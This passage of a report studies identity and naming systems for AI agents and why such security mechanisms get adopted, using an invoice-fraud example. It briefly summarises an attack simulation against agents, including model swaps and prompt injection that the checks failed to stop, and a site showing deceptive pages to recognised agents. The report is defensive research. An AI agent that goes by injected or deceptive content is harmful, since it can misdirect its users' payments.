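Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DNS*, argue that neither domains nor web certificates will suit billions or trillions of agents. Agents may move between servers every few seconds, while DNS changes can take minutes or hours to reach everyone. An ordinary lookup can also reveal who is looking for what. They propose an index called NANDA with two layers:

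- The index holds a signed record of at most 120 bytes for each agent, containing its identifier and the web addresses where more information is available. These records rarely change.
- A separate document, called AgentFacts, lists the agent's current addresses and abilities. It can change often, and outside organisations can sign the claims in it.

NANDA would also accept agents from company registries and agents that use *decentralised identifiers*, which lead to a document listing the holder's keys without requiring one central registry. Some use a blockchain and others an ordinary domain. Prakash objects that such an identifier can prove control of a key, but a client still needs an outside reason to trust whoever controls it.

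A new index is most justified where addresses change quickly or lookups must stay private. But quickly changing addresses don't by themselves require replacing the DNS, because a DNS record can point to a document that changes every few seconds. ANS does roughly this with its metadata files.

Some of NANDA's targets also look hard to meet together. Its index records carry 64-byte Ed25519 signatures. If the signature counts towards the 120-byte target, only 56 bytes are left for an identifier and up to three web addresses. The median service address in Seethiraju and colleagues' data was 70 bytes.

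Raskar and colleagues also promise to withdraw credentials in under a second by making them last less than five minutes. But a client that accepts stored credentials until they expire could keep accepting one that has been withdrawn for almost five minutes. To detect the withdrawal sooner, the client would have to request fresh status information every time, which browsers gave up doing for web certificates.

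A name such as @acme would be as desirable in this index as acme.com is in the DNS, so somebody would still have to decide which Acme gets it.

### Parts already in use

The systems that companies have put into service each do a smaller job.

**Agent cards.** Google introduced the A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol in 2025 for agents that work with other agents. Each agent publishes a *card*, a file that gives its name, provider, skills and contact address. Since July 2025 the specification has allowed providers to sign their cards, but unsigned cards are still valid. Prakash criticises the identities on A2A cards as self-declared. A signature helps when a client gets a card from a directory instead of the provider's own site, because it would reveal any change made to the card after signing. It doesn't prove the provider's identity by itself, because an impostor can put another company's name on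 a card and sign it with his own key.

**Names in the MCP registry.** The public registry of MCP servers, which opened as a preview in September 2025, publishes an entry only if its name passes a check. To use a name starting with "example.acme/", a publisher has to prove control of acme.example with a DNS record or a file on its website. To use "io.github.acme/", the publisher has to log in to GitHub as "acme". The registry also requires many packages to contain the matching server name, which stops a publisher from claiming somebody else's package. But an impostor who controls acme-billing.example can still publish under "example.acme-billing/", and the check doesn't show whether a later release behaves like the one the user approved.

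**Signed web requests.** Websites have long recognised automated visitors by the name they give and the network address they come from. Anyone can copy the name, and several programs may share an address. With *Web Bot Auth*, the visitor signs its requests:

1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys in a file on its own domain.
2. The agent signs each request. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and has an expiry time, so another site can't reuse it.
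3. The agent also sends the location of the key file.
4. The site fetches the key and verifies the signature.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services added support for checking such signatures while the IETF was still drafting the standard. A site can use the signature to let a known agent through a filter that blocks other bots. The signature doesn't show which user sent the agent or how much the agent may spend.

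Web Bot Auth could even help a thief. If the thief's site, acme-billing.example, can reliably recognise a particular company's agent, he can show that agent a page tuned to deceive it and show everyone else a harmless one. Sites can often recognise agents in other ways, though, so Web Bot Auth may not add much to this risk.

### A simulation of checks between organisations

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested several kinds of check together in November 2026. In ATI, organisations exchange the public keys of their CAs in advance. Each then checks the other's agents in stages:

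- *identity*: the agent signed the request with its own key;
- *trust*: a CA that the organisation has accepted certified that key, and the certificate is still valid;
- *attestation*: the model, tools and instructions match an approved list;
- *policy*: the agent may take the particular action it has requested.

A fifth part keeps a signed log of what agents did, but doesn't block anything. The researchers simulated a federation of eight universities' offices, with teams of agents for tasks such as admissions and financial aid. They tried 14 attacks in two of the organisations, usually 75 times each, with five language models and five wordings. A panel of five models, four of which were also being tested, judged whether each attack had been stopped.

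Without any checks, 43% of attacks failed, often because the model refused to cooperate. Adding all four stages of checks raised the failure rate to 84%. The success rate on ordinary tasks barely changed, from 91% to 92%.

The average hides three different results:

| Attacks | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight that a check fully covered, such as an expired certificate | 43% | 100% |
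| Two that the policy rules partly covered | 15% | 73% |
| Four that no check measurably affected, such as prompt injection | 56% | 58% |

The 84% therefore depends heavily on the choice of attacks. For three of the eight attacks in the first row, Nguyen and Husain ran only the baseline and the stage that stopped the attack, and assumed later stages would give the same result.

In the trials, attestation checks stopped every attack that swapped an agent's model for another. Without attestation, nothing stopped these attacks, because the new model did the work it was given.

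This is close to the overnight change at Acme, but ATI would catch only some versions of it, because an agent's own organisation writes the approved list. If a thief or a careless employee swapped the model, the agent would no longer match the list and other organisations would reject it. But if Acme's management chose the new model, its CA could approve it the same night. The software the researchers released also relies on a report from the computer running the agent, and can't detect a false report if a thief controls that computer.

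The simulation ran in a single program, so no message crossed a real network. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are far behind current ones. Using older models affects the baseline most, because a stronger model might refuse more attacks by itself. The rules that check signatures and dates would work the same with any model.

### What is finished and what isn't

By December 2026, the work had reached these stages:

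| Stage | Work |
| --- | --- |
| Draft specifications | ANS, DNS-AID and APKI |
| Research designs with test software | AIP, ATI and NANDA |
| In service | A2A cards with optional signatures, MCP registry name checks, and Web Bot Auth |

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF's website, so a draft there isn't an IETF standard. The April 2026 drafts of ANS and APKI were due to expire in October, because all such drafts expire after six months unless somebody renews them. GoDaddy, the domain seller that employs ANS's first author, also opened an ANS registration interface to developers in late 2025. NANDA's own list of goals showed private lookups and rapid changes of address as only partly specified in 2025.

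Some companies also certify agents privately. Sharif cites a March 2026 survey by the security company HID Global in which 16% of enterprises were already issuing certificates to AI agents. Such a certificate may be useful inside the company even if a supplier doesn't recognize it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants to start from established standards. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a project to show how those standards could apply to agents. The proposal received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

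In August, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo drew on those comments in NIST's *Back to the Future*. They recommend that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that runs it. Many people instead give an agent their own password, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. For companies, Fisher and Galluzzo point to OAuth 2.0, which lets a user grant a program limited access without handing over a password, and SPIFFE, which issues short-lived credentials to running software. They consider consumers' agents a harder problem, because a shop has little control over them and may not be able to tell one from a person.

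They also warn that frequent approval requests train people to click "allow" without thinking. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, lists the project as still collecting comments, with a draft project description to come. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI.)

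The scope of NIST's project limits how much it can help with payees. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the project doesn't aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources. An unfamiliar invoicing agent that calls itself Acme would be one of those.

### The Acme payment under each design

Most of these systems could tell Acme or a bank something about the user's agent. Most could also help that agent recognise Acme, but only from a correct starting point:

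| Design | Can Acme identify the user's agent? | Can the user's agent identify Acme? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ANS | Yes, if the agent is registered | Yes, if the firm has Acme's domain or verified LEI on file |
| DNS-AID or a single DNS record | No | Yes, if the firm has Acme's domain |
| AIP | Yes, and it can see who authorised the agent | Yes, if the firm has Acme's key or domain |
| APKI | Yes, if Acme accepts the agent's root CA | Yes, if the firm accepts Acme's root CA and has its agent's exact name |
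| NANDA | Yes, if the agent presents credentials that Acme accepts | Yes, if the firm has Acme's identifier or trusts whoever vouched for it |
| Signed A2A card | Not from Acme's card | Yes, if the firm has Acme's key or domain |
| MCP registry | No | Only as the publisher of a tool, and only if the firm has Acme's domain or GitHub name |
| Web Bot Auth | Yes, but usually only the company that runs it | No |
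| ATI | Yes, if the two firms have exchanged CA keys | Yes, when Acme's agent sends the request and the firm has its CA key |

If the firm has no such record, the thief can pass the checks in nearly all these designs with his own domain or key, without forging anything. ATI would block him until someone at the firm accepted his CA key as Acme's. None of the nine designs by itself shows that a bank account belongs to Acme, although Acme's agent could sign a message containing the account number.

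The firm still has to make one careful check when it takes on a supplier. The phone call that confirms Acme's bank account could also confirm its domain and the fingerprint of its agent's key. Acme could then announce a change of bank in a message signed with that key, and the payment program could reject any announcement without a valid signature. A thief who stole the key could sign a false announcement, so the firm should still call Acme about large payments.

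## Why some identity mechanisms were adopted and others were not

The proposals for naming and certifying agents will protect few payments unless many suppliers and buyers use them, and many sound security protocols were never widely adopted. IETF Journal's *Security Protocol Failures* attributes this less to technical faults than to misjudged risks, economics and poor usability.

### A model of adoption

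Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, compare what a user gains from a security technology with what it costs her. The gain usually grows as other people adopt it. In a slightly extended version of their model, a party adopts when

B(x) + P > S + qL

Here x is the share of other parties already using the mechanism, B(x) is the party's own benefit at that level of use, and P is the penalty for staying out. S is the set-up cost, q is the chance that adopting breaks the party's own service, and L is the loss if it does.

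Breakage alone can decide whether a mechanism is adopted, though Ozment and Schechter treat all the costs as one amount. *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* (2013), which tested more than 500,000 clients, explains that signing a domain protects visitors whose resolvers check signatures but cuts off visitors whose resolvers mishandle them.

Suppose 1,000 suppliers could sign their invoices, and each would gain B(x) = 200x pounds a year, where x is the share of suppliers that sign. Signing costs each supplier £60 a year to set up, and a 2% yearly chance of a fault that costs £2,000 adds an average of £40 a year. If everyone signed, each supplier would be £100 a year better off. But the first supplier to sign would pay £100 a year and gain almost nothing, so no supplier goes first.

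| Change | Yearly cost of signing | Share that must already sign before another supplier gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | £100 | 50% |
| A subsidy pays for set-up | £40 | 20% |
| The same, and better software cuts faults to 0.5% | £10 | 5% |
| £50 penalty for not signing | £100 | 25% |
| £110 penalty for not signing | £100 | None |

The subsidy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because whoever signs first still does so at a loss. A penalty of £110 gets everyone to sign at once. It would also work if it applied to only 550 of the suppliers, since the rest would then benefit from signing.

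These thresholds depend on the shape of B(x). Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve in which early adopters add more to B(x) than later ones. With B(x) = 50 ln(1 + 53.6x), which also reaches £200 when everyone signs, the threshold in the first row falls from 50% to about 12%.

Another problem with authentication is that an unsigned invoice may come from a thief or from an honest supplier who hasn't adopted signatures. A buyer who accepts unsigned invoices gains little from checking the signed ones, because a thief can leave the signature out. But if she refuses unsigned invoices when only 10% of her 50 suppliers sign, she must turn away 45 of them. Ozment and Schechter propose giving the buyer a statement she can verify that a particular supplier always signs, so that she can refuse unsigned invoices from that supplier alone.

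### HTTPS

By 2006, HTTPS adoption had stalled. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use it, but Ozment and Schechter report fewer than 300,000 certificates in total, at a time when .com alone had 40 million names. Certificates cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and a site that took no payments had little reason to buy one.

Let's Encrypt removed most of the cost and work of getting a certificate when it began issuing them free and automatically in September 2015. Browsers then gave websites more reason to get one. Chrome started to label unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers "Not secure" in January 2017, and extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018.

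The encrypted share of web connections rose from below 30% to around 80% worldwide in about five years and has stayed there, according to ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt. In the United States it is close to 95%. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, ISRG's director, Aas (2025), gives a starting point of 39% of page loads, perhaps because he counts from a later date. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, reports that 98.9% of requests from people and 94.6% of all requests were encrypted this summer. The share among automated visitors must therefore be below 94.6%.

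These figures can't be used to separate the effects of free certificates and browser labels, because the two arrived too close together. Many site owners also didn't decide to adopt certificates themselves, because their hosting companies did it for them. ISRG says that Squarespace and Shopify, which host other people's sites and shops, contributed significantly to the first day it issued a million certificates, in September 2018.

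Another advantage of HTTPS was that browsers had supported it since the 1990s, so a site that switched in 2015 protected nearly all its visitors from the first day.

### DNSSEC

DNSSEC helps only if the domain's owner signs and the visitor's resolver validates. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, puts signing at 7% and validation at 36% in 2025. If the two were independent, about 2.5% of lookups would have both. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), using Cloudflare's data, reports that 9.9% of queries went to signed domains and only 0.57% were validated end to end. The measures differ, but both suggest that DNSSEC protects very few lookups.

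DNSSEC adoption is also growing slowly. Osterweil (2026), in *DNSSEC, DANE & RPKI Deployments Around the World*, counts 795,410 more DS records, which link a signed domain to its parent, in the five months to the end of February 2026. That is about two million a year, compared with about 380 million domains worldwide. At that pace, it would take about 80 years before half of them were signed.

Manual set-up is part of the reason. A domain's owner often has to copy a hash of her key from one company's control panel to another's, and repeat this whenever the key changes. Some country registries, including those for .ch, .cz and .se, now collect the new hash automatically from a signed record in the owner's zone. Registries for generic endings such as .com, which holds 42% of the world's domains, need ICANN's approval before they can do the same.

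Breakage probably matters more to large sites, which lose the most from an hour offline. *DNSSEC scans for insecure keys* (Dukhovni, 2026) counts some 25 million signed domains, of which only about 54,000 are among the million most popular websites. About 5.4% of popular sites sign, slightly less than the average, even though these are the sites attackers most want to impersonate. Another reason for the low share may be that some hosting companies sign all their small customers' domains by default.

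Two outages in 2026 show how large L can be. On 5 May, Germany's registry mistakenly published bad signatures for the whole of .de during a routine key change. Validating resolvers had to reject every fresh answer for a .de name (Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley 2026, *When DNSSEC goes wrong*). Cloudflare's resolver kept serving many old answers from memory, and after 2 hours and 47 minutes its staff turned off validation for .de. They accepted that attackers could now forge answers because they believed no user "would prefer a SERVFAIL over an unvalidated response" (SERVFAIL is the error the resolver was returning). On 3 July, a failed key change caused the same problem for Albania's .al, which carries the country's banks and government services (Cloudflare 2026).

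An internet provider whose resolvers didn't validate had no outage on either day. This may help explain why APNIC (2025) found some providers turning validation off while others were turning it on. Realtime Register, a registrar, warns that since March 2026 DigiCert has refused to issue a certificate if it finds DNSSEC errors, so a domain owner who mishandles her signatures can now also be left without a new certificate.

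In 2006 Ozment and Schechter expected government requirements, subsidised software and bundled features to bring DNSSEC to those who would benefit, though they left open how quickly. One such feature was a DNS record that would make browsers require HTTPS, which would have been nearly worthless without DNSSEC. HSTS later met the same need without DNSSEC. Because TLS already catches most forged addresses, signing DNS records has little remaining benefit for most sites, even if everyone else signs theirs.

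### DANE

DANE could have made DNSSEC much more valuable, because it lets a domain's owner do without CAs. Acme would publish a TLSA record like this:

`_443._tcp.acme.example. TLSA 3 1 1 [hash]`

The start of the name refers to port 443, which HTTPS uses. The 3 tells clients to accept this key whether or not a CA has vouched for it. The next number means that the hash covers only the public key, so Acme can renew its certificate with the same key and leave the record alone. The last number stands for the hash function SHA-256. A client that supports DANE then

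1. looks up the record and validates it with DNSSEC;
2. connects to the server and receives its certificate;
3. hashes the public key in the certificate;
4. disconnects if the result differs from the record.

Other settings still require the CA's signature and use the record as an extra restriction. Either way, an intruder at an unrelated CA could no longer impersonate Acme.

No major browser checks a website's certificate against its DANE record, so a website gains almost nothing from publishing one. Browser makers would gain little by adding a check that few sites support. DANE has done better in email, where the sending server checks the receiving server's key against the record and holds the message back if they don't match. SIDN's *Growth of DANE security for mail slows down* (2021) counted 2.8 million mail domains with DANE, 1.2 million of them from one hosting company, one.com. The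 email-security vendor DMARCguard (2026) cites a current total of about 3.95 million, but also an academic scan that found DANE at only 0.1% of about four million popular domains.

SSHFP records, which depend on DNSSEC in the same way, are rarer still.

### Email authentication

Three mechanisms help a mail server decide whether a message really comes from the domain it claims:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) is a DNS record listing the servers that may send mail for a domain.
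- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds the sending domain's signature to each message. The public key is in the DNS.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the domain the reader sees matches one that SPF or DKIM has verified. The domain's DMARC record asks receivers to deliver failing mail as usual ("none"), treat it as suspicious ("quarantine") or refuse it ("reject").

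A DMARC record set to "reject" is close to the statement Ozment and Schechter wanted. A domain owner publishes it to tell receivers that they can safely refuse unverified mail from that domain, without having to refuse unverified mail from every domain.

*Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF on 56.5% of 12 million domains. The large mail providers did much to spread email authentication. Gmail began to require some form of it in 2022, and unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Google and Yahoo tightened their rules in 2024, and anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts now needs SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Unauthenticated messages fell by a further 65% that year, or 265 billion messages, according to Google figures reported in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and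 email authentication matter*.

But the rule accepts a DMARC record set to "none". *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found DMARC records at 458,467 of the million most popular domains in July 2026. Only 46.9% of those, about 215,000, had a policy of requesting that receivers quarantine or reject all failing mail, and that share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in a month. The most common record, used by 58,064 domains, sets the policy to "none" and includes no request for reports of failures.

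The "none" and "reject" settings use the same kind of record, and switching between them means changing one word, so they take about the same effort to set up. Gmail can slow down bulk mail from a domain with no record, and a record set to "none" is enough to meet its rule without disrupting any mail. "Reject" gives the sender no further benefit under that rule and can cause real mail to be lost, such as messages from mailing lists. Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for his family, replied to Berezin that he feared even "quarantine" would make his delivery problems worse.

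A stricter mandate led to stricter use of DMARC. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC within a year and to progress to its strictest policy, "reject". *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% in 18 months, and later passed 99%. Agencies have to obey such orders, whereas Google has no such authority over private businesses. Still, neither the agencies nor the businesses did much more than their mandates required.

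DMARC wouldn't stop the thief in the Acme example from using his own domain. He could publish all three records for acme-billing.example and set the policy to "reject".

### Certificate Transparency and the gatekeepers

Certificate authorities (CAs) had little to gain from publishing their own mistakes, so nearly all the pressure to adopt Certificate Transparency, which records certificates in public logs, had to come from browser makers. Chrome required logging for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Apple followed that October, and Firefox in 2025. If a CA had refused, these browsers would have rejected its new certificates, and it could not have sold them.

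The requirement applied to a few dozen CAs, and most of their customers didn't have to do anything, whereas DNSSEC requires action by millions of domain owners or their hosting companies. TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Cloudflare counted 10.94 billion certificates logged in the first quarter of 2026.

| Mechanism | Benefit to the first adopter | Penalty for staying out | Main risk of adopting | Current use |
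| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HTTPS | High, because browsers already supported it | Browser warnings | An expired certificate | 98.9% of requests from people |
| CT | Almost none for the CA | Browsers reject its certificates | A log operator fails | Nearly all public web certificates |
| DMARC set to "none" | Reports, if the owner asks for them | Trouble sending bulk mail to Gmail | Almost none | About 243,000 of the million most popular domains, including partly enforced policies |
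| DMARC fully enforced | Less forged mail | No extra penalty from Gmail | Lost mail | About 215,000 of them |
| DNSSEC signing | Small | None for most owners | The domain disappears | About 7% of domains |
| DANE for websites | Almost none | None | The site rejects its visitors' connections | Almost none |

A model like this is easy to fit after the fact, since nobody measured B or q for most of these mechanisms beforehand. The two DMARC rows are the best evidence for the model, because the two cases are alike in most other ways. Key pinning also fits, since sites faced no penalty for not adopting it and it could lock visitors out for months. Extended validation had a different weakness, in that customers hardly noticed the company name that site owners were paying for.

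A few organisations helped each widely adopted mechanism spread, and those organisations now have a great deal of power. Google and Microsoft receive the mail for 38.6% of the popular domains that accept mail. Let's Encrypt issued 54.4% of certificates in the first quarter of 2026. If it went down for a week, there would be little harm to sites with 90-day certificates, which normally renew them weeks before they expire, but sites with seven-day certificates could go down. Such organisations also decide how much protection everyone gets, and Google chose a very low level for DMARC.

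### The same barriers for agents

Acme gains nothing from registering its invoicing agent with ANS until buyers' agents check for registrations. If 10% of suppliers register and 10% of buyers check, only about 1% of payments benefit. Signed web requests avoid most of this problem because an agent that signs its requests can get past a site's bot filter today, whatever other agents do.

Companies can also start by using an identity mechanism only for their own agents. SSH spread this way, because a company got nearly the full benefit from using it on its own servers. But internal use doesn't guarantee wider use. Ozment and Schechter give the example of IPsec, a standard for encrypting any internet traffic. Companies used it to connect staff to the office, but this did nothing for its use between strangers. Certificates that firms issue to their own agents could also remain internal. Many firms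 don't yet give their agents separate identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 21.9% for organisations that do. Another 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs.

A failure could be worse for agents than for websites because an agent's certificate under APKI normally lasts only an hour. If Acme's certificate authority failed for as long as .de did for users of Cloudflare's resolver, the certificates of all the agents it certifies would expire before it was repaired. Operators who have been through such a failure will want longer-lived certificates or a way to turn off the check.

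Such switches weaken the check even when nobody uses them. ANS already fails open, and a thief can sometimes cause the failure himself. The buyer can close this gap one supplier at a time, without waiting for universal adoption. Once the buyer has confirmed Acme's key, its payment program can store "Acme always signs" in the supplier's record and refuse anything unsigned from Acme, much as a browser stores a site's HSTS instruction.

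Competing standards divide x between them. Suppose all the suppliers in the earlier example adopt a system, but split equally among three incompatible ones. Each system then gives its users a benefit of £67 a year at a cost of £100, so suppliers start to drop out even though all of them had adopted one. Seethiraju and colleagues list DNS-ID, DAN, AgentDNS and AGNTCY as candidates besides ANS, DNS-AID and NANDA, and note that the large AI platforms have their own closed registries. Otsuka and colleagues find that commercial products for agent identity use incompatible credential formats and trust roots.

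### Who could play the browser's part

Model developers look most like browser makers. A few companies supply the models behind many agents, and they could make their own agent products refuse to pay anyone whose identity can't be confirmed. But customers can switch to a rival's agent if theirs refuses to pay honest suppliers. Browser makers also feared losing users, so they didn't put warnings on every unencrypted page until most traffic was encrypted. Model developers also have less control than browser makers over how their product connects to the internet, because customers build agents with their own tools.

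**Payment networks** can make identity checks a condition of getting paid, as Visa and Mastercard did with HTTPS. They can also shift fraud losses to whoever hasn't adopted a mechanism. In October 2015, the American card networks began charging most counterfeit-card fraud to whichever side, shop or bank, hadn't adopted chip cards. Such a rule raises P without requiring inspections. It wouldn't cover the Acme invoice, which the firm pays by bank transfer, unless the banks adopted a similar rule.

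**Cloud and hosting platforms** can switch a mechanism on for all their customers, as one.com did with DANE. They are well placed to identify visiting agents because they already run bot filters. They have less reason to check whether a customer using the name Acme is the right Acme, since they also earn money from customers who are thieves.

Governments can require their own agencies, and sometimes banks, to adopt an identity mechanism. The EU, for example, made banks check payees' names. But laws take years to introduce and don't apply across borders. Otsuka and colleagues also found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

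For payments, banks and payment networks are in the best position. They know whose account it is, can stop the payment, and in many cases already bear part of the loss, while no model developer does all three.

### Why agents might be different

Agents could adopt identity mechanisms faster than websites did. A developer that runs its agents on its own servers can change what they check overnight, without waiting for users to install anything. When an agent pays the wrong party, someone loses a definite sum, whereas a site owner who skipped DNSSEC usually lost nothing. Much of S is the work of editing records and renewing certificates, which coding agents can now do. If they do it well, S could fall for every mechanism in the table, including DNSSEC.

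Buyers' agents can move quickly, but they need keys or records to check, and the millions of suppliers like Acme who must publish them will move more slowly. An agent that can edit DNS records can also break them, so q might rise as S falls. Invoice fraud by email already costs businesses billions of dollars a year, yet most popular domains with a DMARC record still don't fully enforce it. The customer who pays the invoice often bears the loss, while the supplier would have to do the work.

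Fast adoption by one side doesn't help much when a mechanism is useful only if both sides adopt it. HTTPS is an encouraging precedent because browsers were ready first, and sites followed once it cost them almost nothing. For agents, the equivalent would be a check that buyers' software already performs, such as a bank's name check, and that a supplier can pass without installing anything.

### Predictions

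The model implies some forecasts for the end of 2028. The probabilities are rough judgements.

| Forecast | What would prove it wrong | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DNSSEC signing stays below 12% of domains | A worldwide count at or above 12% | 85% |
| No single naming system for agents reaches a tenth of the million most popular domains | A public scan that finds one at 100,000 or more of them | 85% |
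| More of those domains check visiting agents' signatures than publish a signed identity for an agent of their own | Scans or platform figures that show the reverse | 75% |
| The first rule that makes several developers' agents refuse unverified payees comes from banks, payment networks or a regulator | Model developers agree on such a rule and enforce it first | 70% |
| If a large platform requires signed agent identities but permits a report-only setting, most participants choose that setting | Most choose to block failures within two years of the rule | 80% |

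The DNSSEC forecast is most likely to fail if ICANN approves automatic updates for .com and a few large registrars then sign every customer's domain by default. The total could then pass 12% within months. That would still fit the model, because S and the number of people who have to decide would both have fallen. Widespread registration with ANS or DNS-AID would be much harder to explain with the model if no host had turned it on by default, nobody required it and few buyers checked.
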